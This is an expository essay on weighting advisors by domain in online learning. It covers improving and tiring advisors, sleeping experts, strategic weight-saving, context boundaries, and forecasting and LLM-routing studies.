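Some advisors improve with practice. If they practise only when the aggregator follows them, its early choices can determine which ones become competent. Suppose two advisors both start at 70 per cent accuracy in a domain and gain one point for every 100 questions they decide, up to 90 per cent. An aggregator that follows the better record will soon favour whichever advisor was lucky at the start. After that advisor has decided 2,000 questions, it is right 90 per cent of the time, while its rival is still at 70. Their records now justify following only the more accurate advisor, although the aggregator's own choices caused the difference in accuracy.

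The usual definition of regret doesn't account for advisors that improve with practice. Heidari, Kearns and Roth give an example with two advisors in *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*. In a version with 100 rounds, one advisor always earns a reward of 0.1. The other earns 0.01 the first time the aggregator follows it, 0.02 the second time, and so on up to 1. An aggregator that always follows the steady advisor earns 10. It has no ordinary regret, because in every round the other advisor, which it has never followed, would have earned only 0.01. But following the other advisor from the start would have earned 50.5. Policy regret measures this loss by comparing the aggregator's reward with what the best sequence of choices would have earned, including the effect of those choices on the advisors.

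Heidari and colleagues also prove that if no advisor gets worse with use, giving every round to the right advisor does at least as well in hindsight as any other policy. Suppose a plan uses two advisors. Giving all the rounds to whichever performs better at the end cannot reduce the total, because that advisor earns at least its final level in each extra round and the other never earned more than that. So when advisors improve with practice, relying on one advisor can be the best policy even if they all start out equal and learn equally fast. Different advisors can still take different domains if practice in one domain doesn't help in others. But if it does help, the advisor who gets the most frequent domain starts with an advantage in all the others.

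The effect reverses if advisors tire. For advisors whose performance declines with use, Heidari and colleagues give a simple greedy method whose policy regret never exceeds the number of advisors, however long the sequence. The best policy would split the work about equally between two equally able advisors who tire at the same rate, because each question one answers makes the other the better choice for the next. People who do tedious work may fit this model.

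Finding the right advisor to develop is difficult. Blum and Ravichandran (2024), in *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, describe two advisors who improve at the same rate for the first half of the available rounds. One then stops improving and the other continues. With 1,000 rounds and a top reward of 1, the better advisor would earn about 500 if used in every round, and the other about 375. An aggregator that spends the first half on the wrong advisor can't recover by switching, because the better one would start from zero and add only about 125 to the 125 already earned. No method can keep its regret to a vanishing share of the rounds in this case, even with two advisors.

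Blum and Ravichandran prove that with k advisors, no method's expected reward in the worst case can exceed 3/√k of the best possible, which is 30 per cent for 100 advisors. In their example, an advisor has to decide a tenth of the rounds before anyone can tell whether it is the best. At most ten of the 100 advisors can get that much practice, so the aggregator has at most about a one in ten chance of finding the best one. One method comes within a constant factor of this limit. It picks an advisor at random, keeps it as long as its performance stays above a rising threshold, and then switches to another at random. Without a rough estimate of how good the best advisor can become, the method falls short by a further factor of about log k.

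These worst cases rely on advisors improving at a steady rate. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) shows that the loss can be smaller if most improvement comes early. With k advisors, the factor by which the aggregator falls short then grows as k^(α/(α+1)), where α is 1 for steady improvement and smaller for learning curves that flatten sooner. For 100 advisors, ignoring constants, this factor is 10 when α = 1 and about 4.6 when α = 0.5.

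If the learning curves are fixed and eventually flatten, the aggregator's policy regret can become a negligible share of the rounds as their number grows. The method of Heidari and colleagues achieves this by giving each remaining advisor one round in turn and dropping those that can no longer catch up. For each advisor, it calculates a pessimistic total, which assumes no further improvement, and an optimistic total, which assumes that improvement continues at its latest rate. It drops an advisor whose optimistic total falls below another's pessimistic total. This is consistent with the result for two advisors above, because there an opponent chooses the learning curves after seeing how many rounds there will be.

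A more direct remedy is to let advisors practise without giving them the decision. Latypov, Suvorikova and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints*, study an aggregator that follows one advisor in each round and trains up to M of the K available. It trains those that could plausibly turn out to be the best, even if their records are still short, and follows the trained advisor whose expected loss is lowest on a cautious estimate. If an advisor's own regret from learning grows as n^α over n training rounds, the aggregator's total regret is, apart from constants and logarithms,

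√(KT/M) + (K/M)^(1−α) × T^α

For ten advisors, 10,000 rounds and α = ½, each of the two terms is about 316 if the aggregator trains one advisor per round and about 141 if it trains five. Latypov and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. They tested their method on dosing data for the blood thinner warfarin, using seven learning classifiers and training two per round. Its total loss was 6,604, compared with 6,589 for the best single classifier.

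The remedy does not work under bandit feedback, because the aggregator has to see how each trained advisor would have done on the question. The aggregator also has to know in advance how fast each advisor learns. Latypov and colleagues leave a version with separate contexts to future work. The method keeps rivals competent enough to take over, but it does not spread decisions among the advisors it trains, and the best one may still make them all.

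Human advisors face the opposite risk of losing skill when an AI system takes over part of their work. Studies of colonoscopy have had conflicting results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists. When working without AI, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomized, so changes in the mix of patients or other trends over time could explain part of the difference.

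Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent after its removal. Neither group's change from before to after was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so the study does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. The endoscopists in both countries kept doing colonoscopies, so neither study shows what happens to advisors whom an institution stops consulting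 altogether.

### Saving up weight for a decisive question

An advisor can also gain influence by choosing when to speak. The SBayes guarantee of Freund and colleagues still holds when advisors do this, but it limits only total regret, and an advisor may care about one decision more than all the others.

Suppose P and Q start with equal weights. In each of ten rounds, P gives a probability of 0.9 to the outcome that occurs and Q, who knows nothing about the subject, gives 0.5. Each round multiplies P's weight relative to Q's by 1.8, so after ten rounds P has 357 times Q's weight. P then sleeps for 1,000 rounds while Q answers alone, and neither weight changes. In the next round both are awake, and the decision is far more important than any before it. P gives 0.01 to the outcome that occurs and Q gives 0.9. The aggregator gives it about 0.012, almost the same as P.

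This doesn't violate the guarantee, which counts log loss in the decisive round the same as in any other. The aggregator loses about 4.3 more than Q in that round, but it lost 5.2 less than Q over the first ten rounds, so its total regret against Q is about −0.9.

A larger panel gives some protection, since SBayes moves weight only among advisors who are awake together. If ten advisors start with equal weights, and P and Q have been awake only with each other, the two still hold a fifth of the total weight between them, so P's share cannot exceed 20 per cent when all ten are awake. P can do the most damage when few other advisors answer the decisive question.

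An institution has several ways to limit the damage further, all with costs:

- It can cap any advisor's share. With a cap of one half, the aggregator's forecast in the decisive round would be about 0.46 instead of 0.012. But a cap also applies to deserved influence. If the aggregator draws its advisor at random, a cap of one half on the physician lowers accuracy in medicine from 91 to about 80 per cent.
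- It can let weights drift back towards their starting values while an advisor sleeps. This also weakens an honest specialist in a field where questions are rare.
- It can count each loss in proportion to the stakes. If one decision matters as much as 1,000 ordinary ones, the earlier regret bound for ten advisors and 10,000 rounds rises from 215 to 215,000 ordinary mistakes, although the total at stake is only about 11,000.
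- It can treat high-stakes questions as a context of their own, so that a record on easy questions does not count there. Such a context may be too rare for the aggregator to learn much about anyone.

A different approach, called incentive-compatible learning, tries to make honest forecasts the best way to gain weight. Under SBayes, an advisor who wants the highest expected weight can do better by exaggerating. Suppose an advisor with very little weight believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance, and the aggregator forecasts 0.6. An honest forecast multiplies the advisor's weight by 1.04 on average. A forecast of 1 multiplies it by 1.17 on average, with a 30 per cent risk of losing all of it.

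One solution is to score forecasts by square loss and raise or lower each advisor's weight in proportion to how far its loss is below or above the panel's weighted average. For the advisor in this example, the expected square loss is 0.21 with an honest forecast and 0.30 with a forecast of 1, so honesty gives the higher expected weight. Rupert Freeman, David Pennock, Chara Podimata and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan developed algorithms of this kind in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) and proved that they combine low regret with an incentive for honesty, for advisors who care only about their weight in the next round. The proof doesn't cover an advisor who saves up influence for one later decision.

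Even advisors that forecast honestly may choose which questions to answer in order to gain weight. Under this kind of update, an advisor expects to gain weight by speaking if its loss is likely to be lower than the weighted average loss of the advisors awake. This encourages advisors to speak in fields they know and stay silent elsewhere, as specialists should, but it equally encourages them to seek out questions where only weak rivals are awake, as P did.

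### Who draws the contexts

Trust by domain gives power to whoever defines the domains. Suppose a hospital has two advisors, A and B, and receives equal numbers of questions about diagnosis and dosing.

| | Diagnosis | Dosing | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor A | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Advisor B | 70% | 85% | 77.5% |

When diagnosis and dosing are separate contexts, A decides on diagnosis, B decides on dosing, and the hospital is right 87.5 per cent of the time. If someone merges the two into one context called "medicine", B decides everything and accuracy falls to 77.5 per cent, even if nobody changes a score or breaks a rule.

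The mix of questions also affects which advisor wins the merged context. B's lead in dosing is larger than A's lead in diagnosis, but A would win if more than five ninths of the questions were about diagnosis. Someone who wants A to decide on dosing could therefore merge the contexts and add diagnostic questions to the record.

Splitting contexts can also favour a weaker advisor. In a context with 25 past questions, an advisor who is right 70 per cent of the time has roughly a one-in-six chance of having a better record than one who is right 80 per cent of the time. An institution that divides a domain into many small contexts therefore gives the weaker advisor some of them by chance. It can give that advisor even more if it draws the boundaries after seeing the results.

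Overlapping contexts can partly solve this problem. Suppose an aggregator uses the advisor-context pairs of Blum and Lykouris and lists diagnosis and dosing as well as medicine. To keep regret low in the two narrower contexts, it must follow A on most diagnostic questions and B on most dosing questions, even though B has the better record in medicine as a whole. An institution could therefore let several parties add contexts but prevent any of them from removing one. Adding contexts weakens the guarantees only slightly.

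This protects only the contexts that someone has thought to list, and it works slowly in rare ones. It also leaves open who labels the questions. If B's supporters can label a diagnostic question as one about dosing, they can send it to B without changing the list. An institution can reduce the temptation by fixing the contexts and the labelling rules before anyone sees the advisors' scores. It can also calculate each advisor's share of decisions under several plausible boundaries between contexts. In the hospital, B's share is 50 per cent under one set of boundaries and 100 per cent under another, so half of the decisions depend on which set is used.

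### Is a monopoly within a domain acceptable?

Even if none of these problems arises, trust by domain may still leave each domain with one decider. Whether that matters is partly a moral question. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished monopoly from dominance. A person or group has a monopoly on a good, such as money, office or education, if it can hold that good against all rivals. A good is dominant if those who have it can use it to get many others, as when money buys office, medical care and favourable verdicts. Walzer argued that egalitarians should worry more about dominance than about monopoly. He would accept many small inequalities as long as success in one sphere did not bring advantages in others, an arrangement he called "complex equality".

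The distinction favours trust by domain for the panel of three. The physician has a monopoly on medical decisions under both rules, but only the overall ranking converts medical skill into authority on questions of law and weather. The problems described above can be seen as further kinds of conversion: practice in one field carries over to another, weight earned on easy questions counts on a decisive one, and a merged context extends a lead in dosing to diagnosis.

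The analogy has limits, because Walzer was writing about social goods. He held that the right way to distribute a good depends on what it means to the members of a society, and that this meaning also sets the boundaries of its sphere. A learning algorithm's contexts have no such basis, and an administrator can quickly redraw them. Walzer also thought it possible but unlikely that the same people would come out ahead in every sphere. If one AI model leads in every context, it decides everything. Under complex equality, that outcome is objectionable only if the model's lead in one domain results from its position in another.

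Another objection is that advice in some domains limits what can be done in others. An advisor on the budget can determine which other advice an institution can afford to follow, and an advisor on security can restrict what it does in every field. The most extreme case is advice on how to define the contexts, which advisors to admit and how to score them. Suppose such questions make up 1 per cent of the total, one advisor settles all of them, and three others share the rest equally. The effective number of advisors is 3.06, which suggests that influence is more dispersed than in the panel of three, even though the advisor with the 1 per cent share can change who holds the other 99 per cent.

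Walzer treated political power as a special case for a similar reason, because those who hold it also guard the boundaries between the other spheres. He rejected the claim that expertise entitles anyone to rule. Using Plato's comparison of the state to a ship, he argued that a navigator knows how to reach a port but the passengers should choose it. On this view, an institution may let its best medical advisor settle medical predictions, but it should not let whoever has the best prediction record choose the contexts, stakes and admissible advisors. The line is hard to draw in practice, because many questions mix prediction with choice. For example, an advisor who answers "should we treat?" is both predicting whether the treatment will extend the patient's life by six months and judging whether six months are worth the side effects, which is not a medical question.

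A monopoly can also be unwise even if only accuracy matters. Log-odds weights justify one only if the leader's odds of being right exceed everyone else's odds multiplied together, and that calculation relies on known accuracies and independent errors. If the leader's accuracy drops from 90 to 80 per cent, the two outsiders at 70 per cent should be able to overrule it when they agree. The institution will notice the drop only if it keeps checking outcomes, and it can use the outsiders only if they are still answering questions in that domain.

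## Tests on recorded forecasts

The calculations so far used panels with known accuracies and mostly independent errors. Real advisors have neither, so researchers have tested specialist methods on recorded forecasts and outcomes. The algorithm goes through the records in order and sees each outcome only after making its own forecast. The researchers then compare its errors with those of other methods.

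### Appointments

In 1997, Blum tested the appointment-predicting system described in the first section, using the professor's calendar and 554 appointments of a second user. Each specialist was awake only when two conditions held, for example that the event was a meeting and the attendees were graduate students. It then predicted the most common outcome of the last five such occasions.

Blum also ran a version with advisors who were always awake. Each looked at two features, such as the type of event and the attendees' position, and predicted the most common outcome of the last five appointments with the same two values. The two versions used nearly the same information, but an always-awake advisor had one weight for all appointments, while the specialists had a separate weight for each combination of values. The test was thus an early comparison between weighting advisors by their overall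 record and weighting them by their record in each context.

| Average share of correct predictions | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system, retrained every night | 53% | 43% |
| Advisors who are always awake | 57% | 58% |
| Specialists | 63% | 62% |

When Blum gave both versions a larger set of 34 features, the specialists' lead over the always-awake advisors shrank to two percentage points for the first user but stayed at about five for the second. Separate weights may not explain the whole lead, because the two versions also updated their weights differently. The specialist version raised a specialist's weight only if the specialist was right and the aggregator was wrong. Accuracy dropped when Blum also raised the weights of specialists that were right when the aggregator was right.

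Part of the lead over the existing system came from faster updating. When Blum let the specialists learn only overnight, their accuracy fell to 59 per cent for the first user and 56 per cent for the second.

### Electricity demand

*Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) used forecasts of demand in Slovakia and France made up to a day ahead. The Slovakian forecasts came from 35 models, whose workings the researchers did not know. They covered 1,095 days, and the reported results are for the hour before noon. The French forecasts came from 24 models and covered every half-hour of 320 days.

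In France, the researchers knew in advance when each model should forecast. Twelve models were inactive through the summer because their forecasts would have duplicated those of three others. Eight were inactive at times when the researchers expected them to do badly, such as near public holidays.

The study measures accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, which penalizes large errors heavily. The last two rows of the table show the best version of each method when it chose its own settings as it went along.

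| Root mean squared error | Slovakia (MW) | France (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the awake models | 31.1 | 0.724 |
| Best single model | 30.4 | 0.782 |
| Best fixed mix, chosen in hindsight | 29.2 | 0.683 or 0.696 |
| Multiplicative weights | 28.2 | 0.640 |
| Fixed share | 27.8 | 0.623 |

Both learning methods beat the best fixed mix in France, whichever of the paper's two figures for that mix is used. Fixed share differs from ordinary multiplicative weights in one step. In every round, it takes a small part of each awake model's weight and divides it equally among the models awake in the next round, so no model's weight falls too low to recover. The learning methods also made fewer large errors than the best single model or the best fixed mix.

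The figures for multiplicative weights come from a version that scores each model by the direction in which it would have moved the combined forecast. Suppose the combined forecast is 60 GW and demand turns out to be 58 GW. A model that forecast 53 GW gains more weight than one that forecast exactly 58 GW, because it would have pulled the combined forecast down faster. A model with large errors can therefore gain weight if those errors offset the other models' errors.

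Scoring by direction also reduces the influence of near-copies. Fifteen of the French models were variants of one model, so with equal starting weights that family began with 62.5 per cent of the total weight. When each of the three families started with a third, the error of the ordinary version fell from 0.724 to 0.696. With scoring by direction, the error was almost the same for both sets of starting weights (0.640 and 0.644).

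In the Slovakian data, the weights kept changing and stayed spread over the whole panel. Unlike the halving rule, these methods searched for a good mix of models, which can require many of them.

Multiplicative weights did no better than a plain average on the French data when the learning rate was about what the worst-case bound recommends. A rate 20,000 times higher lowered the error from 0.724 to 0.631. Devaine and colleagues therefore ran one copy of the algorithm for each of several rates and always followed the copy with the lowest loss so far. This worked well but has no proven guarantee. Giving each model its own learning rate did not improve accuracy.

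### Temperature forecasts that are usually wrong

In the French electricity study, the calendar showed when most of the specialists should sleep, but a forecast that is useful only in unexpected weather has no such schedule. Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*, with 11 temperature forecasts for 33 French weather stations. The data covered 1,253 days between March 2020 and September 2023, with lead times of 6 to 84 hours. They ran a separate aggregation for each of the 594 pairs of station and lead time.

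Six of the forecasts came from three weather models, each in a raw and a statistically corrected form. The other five were quantiles from an ensemble, a set of model runs that shows how uncertain the weather is. According to the ensemble, the temperature has only a 10 per cent chance of falling below the 10 per cent quantile, so this forecast is too cold on most days.

Without sleeping experts, the best aggregation method was Bernstein Online Aggregation (BOA), which has a second-order regret bound. Its root mean squared error was 1.24°C, compared with 1.41°C for the plain average and 1.37°C for the best single forecast at each station and lead time. The best fixed mix chosen in hindsight reached 1.23°C.

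The National Blend of Models, the American weather service's method, corrects each forecast for its recent bias and then gives all the forecasts fairly similar weights. Its error was 1.31°C. BOA was significantly more accurate for 93 per cent of the pairs, although it soon gave the biased quantiles almost no weight. The method with more even weights therefore had larger errors, but it also altered the forecasts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spreading weight.

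For about ten days in December 2021, every forecast made 48 hours ahead for Chamonix, in the French Alps, was far too warm except the 10 and 30 per cent quantiles. BOA had almost stopped using these two biased quantiles, so it made several large errors in a row.

An example with invented numbers shows why it could not adapt in time. Suppose the cold quantile's squared error averages 5 more per day than the leading forecast's. After 600 days, its total squared error is 3,000 higher. If its squared error is 25 lower per day during a cold spell, it needs 120 days to erase that difference, but the spell lasts ten days.

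One remedy is to discard old results. Pfitzner and colleagues tried this with sliding windows, which count only a fixed number of recent days. A 500-day window made the weights change much faster but still missed the Chamonix event. Shorter windows made the aggregation less accurate on average, though even a 60-day window was enough to beat the best single forecast. Accuracy improved markedly once the window reached about a year and so included the same season of the previous year.

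### Learning when to wake a forecast

In *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II*, Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2025) treated the four most biased quantile forecasts as specialists and trained a second model to set when they were awake. The other seven forecasts were always awake.

The second model uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It predicts the error that BOA would make without the four specialists. Its inputs include how much the forecasts disagree and how far they missed the first temperature observed after the weather models started their run. These are similar to the checks a human forecaster might make at the start of a working day. The rule is then simple:

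- If the trees expect BOA to be at least 0.5°C too warm, the 10 and 30 per cent quantiles wake up.
- If they expect it to be at least 0.5°C too cold, the 70 and 90 per cent quantiles wake up.
- Otherwise all four sleep.

The algorithm uses the agreement trick for a sleeping quantile, so sleeping does not lower its weight. The researchers retrained the trees before every forecast, using only earlier days from the same station and lead time. For the first 100 days there was too little data to train them, so the specialists slept. In trials, pooling the data from all stations and lead times made the results worse, even though it gave the trees far more examples.

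The trees sort days into three categories: too warm, too cold and neither. Pfitzner and colleagues derive a regret bound that depends on how often they choose the wrong one. The benchmark can follow a different suitable forecast every day. For each predicted category p and actual category a, let n(p, a) be the number of such days and r(p, a) the aggregator's largest excess loss on any of them. Then

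regret ≤ Σ n(p, a) × r(p, a), summed over the nine combinations

If the excess loss is at most 1 on a correctly classified day and at most 4 on a misclassified one, then 100 extra misclassifications raise the bound by 300. The bound shows how mistakes in waking add up, but it is much weaker than the ln N bound for SBayes. Even with perfect classification, it can grow in proportion to the number of days, so it does not show that the aggregator will eventually match the benchmark.

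### Gains and failures

The table compares BOA with and without the sleeping specialists. The second measure is the error that only 5 per cent of forecasts exceed.

| | Root mean squared error, without → with | Error exceeded 5% of the time, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| All stations and lead times | 1.24 → 1.21°C | 2.53 → 2.46°C |
| Between −1 and 1°C, November and December | 1.45 → 1.29°C | 2.53 → 2.15°C |
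| Chamonix, 48 hours ahead | 1.68 → 1.54°C | 3.53 → 3.06°C |

The overall gain is small. The reduction in root mean squared error was statistically significant for 36.4 per cent of the pairs of station and lead time, and the reduction in large errors for only 5.9 per cent. The method was not significantly worse than plain BOA for any pair. Compared with the best fixed mix, its root mean squared error was significantly lower for 31.3 per cent of the pairs and significantly higher for 23.1 per cent.

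The gains were larger where errors matter more. Near freezing point, where one degree can decide whether rain or snow falls, the root mean squared error fell by 11 per cent. During the cold spell at Chamonix, the trees activated the right quantiles, and the combined forecast moved much closer to the observed temperatures.

At four stations in the south of France (Montpellier, Orange, Perpignan and Tarbes), the method did not tend to reduce large errors. It also helped less with daytime temperatures than with night-time ones, and least of all with forecasts 84 hours ahead. Either the trees could not predict BOA's errors in these cases, or the quantiles they activated were too extreme.

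The trees were not very good classifiers, scoring 0.23 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1. Perfect classification would have cut the root mean squared error from 1.21 to 1.08°C. In a second thought experiment, Pfitzner and colleagues kept the real trees but assumed that the forecast had no error whenever a tree woke a specialist. The error then fell to 0.89°C, and they concluded that better specialists would help more than better decisions about when to wake them. But the comparison is biased toward that conclusion, because the second scenario removes all error on many days, while the first still combines imperfect forecasts.

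The researchers chose the 0.5°C threshold and the tree settings using data from September 2023 to February 2025, after the test period. They therefore did not fit these choices to the test outcomes, but a forecaster in 2020 would not have had the data to make them this way.

Fixed share, the best method for electricity, added noise to the temperature forecasts. Pfitzner and colleagues suggest that it suits lasting changes, whereas a biased temperature forecast is usually the best one for only a few days. A learned waking rule can react within a day, but only to situations that show up in its inputs.

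The waking rule also affects how much influence a specialist has. The four quantiles had much larger weights when awake than they had under plain BOA. If the trees had often woken them on the wrong days, the same quantiles would have lost weight even though their forecasts were unchanged. In an institution, whoever set the waking rule would have some control over whose advice counts, as would whoever set the boundaries between contexts.

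### Advisors who choose their own questions

Advisors who answer different questions are hard to compare by their average errors, and the electricity data show distortions in both directions. In Slovakia, some good models tended to make no forecast on difficult days. The best single model had an error of 30.4 MW, while even the best sequence of models with up to ten switches, chosen in hindsight, had an error of 32.1 MW because it had to produce a forecast every day. In France, the models were more active when demand was hard to predict, which made the best single model look worse than the plain average.

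Forecasting tournaments have the same problem when people can choose their own questions. Suppose one entrant answers 50 easy questions with an average squared error of 0.10, and another answers 50 hard ones with an average of 0.20. The first has the lower error, but if the other entrants averaged 0.08 on the easy questions and 0.30 on the hard ones, the first did slightly worse than the field and the second did much better.

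A score relative to the field corrects for difficulty as per-advisor regret does. The organizers still have to choose whether to total or average these scores. A total rewards people who beat the field on many questions, while an average lets someone keep a high score by answering one question well and then stopping. Either way, forecasters still have an incentive to seek out weak rivals.

No scoring rule can show how someone would have done on topics they avoided. Suppose a forecaster answers only questions about elections and inflation and outscores the other forecasters on both. This could reflect general forecasting skill or knowledge of those two subjects. To find out which, tournament organizers would have to assign everyone questions from several topics, including some they would rather skip, and check whether the same people lead in each. The calendar, electricity and temperature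 tests can't answer this either, since each covers a single subject and all their advisors are algorithms.

### Advisors that do not react

Replaying recorded forecasts compares aggregation methods fairly only if the advisors would have given the same answers under each method. Weather models meet this condition because their forecasts don't depend on the weight they receive. As Pfitzner and colleagues note, the predictions don't affect the weather either. A physician who loses influence, however, might start to exaggerate, stop answering or get out of practice, so a record made under one method would not show how that physician would behave under another.

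The weights in a replay also don't measure power. In the French electricity study, one team set up all 24 models and decided when each one slept. Even if the algorithm had weighted every model equally, for an effective number of 24, that team would still have controlled every forecast.

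## Measured differences between AI models across domains

The advisors in the calendar, electricity and weather tests each covered a narrow problem. A general-purpose language model answers questions about almost anything, so it is nearly always awake, and we can't use its abstentions to tell where it is less competent. Trusting such models by domain can spread decisions among them only if their records differ from one domain to another. Researchers have measured these differences mainly to decide which model should answer which query.

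Engineers call this choice routing. A router is an aggregator that picks one model for each query, usually before any model has answered. Studies compare routers with the best single model, used for every query, and with an oracle, a score computed afterwards that counts a query as correct if at least one model got it right.

The oracle's score is a generous upper limit because it also counts lucky guesses. If 14 models knew nothing and guessed independently on questions with four options, each would be right 25 per cent of the time, but the oracle would score 98 per cent because at least one model would be right on that share of the questions. The gap between the best single model and the oracle therefore overstates how much the models' skills differ.

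### Different leaders, mostly small leads

In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 33 models to questions from 21 test sets, and reported that no model led in every domain. They put 20 small open models in one pool and 13 flagship models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in another. The figures below are calculated from their published scores, with each test set counted equally and credited to its top scorer, or split equally between tied models.

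| | 20 small models, 15 test sets | 13 flagship models, 10 test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Models that lead or tie on at least one test set | 9 | 4 |
| Effective number of models | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Average score of the best single model | 69.2% (Qwen3-8B) | 65.6% (GPT-5) |
| Average score of the leaders | 73.2% | 68.8% |

Trusting models by domain would spread decisions widely among the small models but much less among the flagships, where GPT-5 led on six test sets and tied on a seventh. In the earlier model of general competence, each domain follows the general order with probability g. The leads in each pool correspond to a g of about 0.15 for the small models and 0.6 for the flagships, though both values are rough because there are so few test sets.

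The choice of models explains part of the contrast. Li and colleagues filled the first pool with models of similar size because larger models usually beat smaller ones. This removes much of the difference in general ability, so which model leads depends on smaller differences.

Most of the leads are also small. Qwen3-8B, the best small model overall, was within 5.5 percentage points of the leader on 13 of the 15 test sets. On the other two, which tested writing short programs, a model trained for programming beat it by 15 and 21 points. Those two tests account for about three fifths of the gain from following the leaders. In the flagship pool, about three fifths of the gain comes from one test of repairing real software, on which GPT-5 solved 16 per cent of the problems and the two leaders solved 35 per cent. On a set of 60 competition mathematics problems, GPT-5 beat the runner-up by one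 problem.

Routers seem to learn little beyond these broad differences. In the small pool, the best ones scored about as well as a rule that sends every query in a test set to the top model for that set. Two leading routers were right on only 23 to 25 per cent of the 410 queries that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly.

### One ability score for every subject

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested whether models have distinct strengths at all. They gathered answers from 26 models available by August 2026 to questions on coding, mathematics, general knowledge, office work and other tasks. They then fitted the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives each model a single ability θ and each question a single difficulty d:

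probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question answers correctly half the time. If its ability is two units higher, it answers correctly 88 per cent of the time, and if it is two units lower, 12 per cent. The subject of the question does not affect these chances, so a model with higher ability has a better chance on every question. This is the earlier case of purely general competence.

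The fitted curves closely matched the models' success rates on questions of increasing difficulty. This match alone does not rule out specialisation, because each band of difficulty mixes several subjects. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the Rasch model with an extended version that gives each AI model up to eight further skills and lets each question depend on them to a different degree. The extension reduced the average log loss on answers not used in fitting from 0.27 to 0.24, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actual results rose from about 76 to 79 per cent.

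The comparison favoured the extended version because, for each question, it could use all the other models' results on that question. A router does not have those results when it chooses a model. The researchers concluded that specialisation was too weak for a router to exploit in a pool that mixes cheap and expensive models. This is the best available measurement of a general competence factor in current AI models, and the factor is large.

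Even with a strong general factor, different models can lead in different domains. Suppose two models have abilities 2.0 and 2.1 units above the difficulty of a typical question, so they are right 88.1 and 89.1 per cent of the time. A bonus of 0.2 in law would raise the first model to 90.0 per cent on legal questions. If half the questions are legal, trusting the better model in each domain splits the decisions equally between the two. The effective number rises from 1 to 2, but overall accuracy rises by only about half a percentage point. When models are closely matched, a very small difference in skill can therefore shift a large share of the decisions.

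### A table with one model for each kind of task

A small difference due to luck can affect decisions in the same way. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 models the same 294 questions, divided equally among seven task types and three languages (Korean, English and Hindi). The task types included arithmetic, coding, extracting data from documents and choosing the right software tool. Lee ran the test twice with identical settings and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times.

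The best single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, answered 245 questions correctly, and the oracle answered 274. A table with the best model for each task type recovered 21 of the 29 questions in that gap, and separate entries for each language recovered two more. Five of the remaining six were coding questions. Lee then replaced some of the table's models with cheaper ones that were about as good. The final table answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33 per run, compared with $7.69 for Claude Opus 5.

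The table has 21 entries, one for each combination of task type and language, and each covers 14 questions. The decision shares follow directly:

| Model | Developer | Entries | Decision share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 6 | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 6 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 4 | 19% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 2 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1 | 5% |
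| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1 | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1 | 5% |

The effective number of models is 4.6, but this supports trust by domain less strongly than it appears to, because differences in competence produced only a small part of the spread. The chosen model scored highest outright in only five of the 21 entries. In ten it tied for first and was chosen because it was cheaper, and in the other six it was one question behind a more expensive model. A change in prices could therefore redistribute most of the decisions even if no model became better or worse.

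Chance also played a large part in which model led. Between the two identical runs, 5.4 per cent of the results changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Gemini 3.7 Flash finished one question behind Claude Opus 5. Across ten reasonable ways of scoring the test, five different models came first.

Lee also stresses that the table was chosen and scored on the same questions, which can inflate its score. Suppose all 14 models were right 83 per cent of the time on every task type and made independent errors. Picking the top scorer in each group of 42 questions would then yield about 17 more correct answers than using the top scorer overall, purely through luck. Real models tend to miss the same questions, which reduces this effect, but the observed gains of 17 to 21 questions are not large enough to rule out luck. Each task type also came from only one source, so the table might reflect quirks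 of the test sets.

### The same idea on new questions

In a fairer test, Wang and colleagues used 2,508 training questions to choose a model for each source of questions, then scored those choices on 800 new questions. They compared this method with a router that ignores the question and picks at random between two cost-efficient models, in proportions that give it the same average cost. Choosing by source beat random choice only at the two lowest budgets, and only when the researchers used the actual cost of each answer. When they used each model's average cost instead, choosing by source matched random choice or did worse.

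The difference between the two ways of charging comes from the length of the answers. A router can look efficient by using the expensive model on sources where answers are short, which saves money without matching each model's skills to the subject.

The researchers also tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. One, vLLM Semantic Router, is close to a pure case of trust by domain. It sorts queries into categories and sends each category to the model with the best past record there. Given eight categories and all the training results, it used six models. If it had sorted every query correctly, the effective number of models would have been between 4.6 and 5.3.

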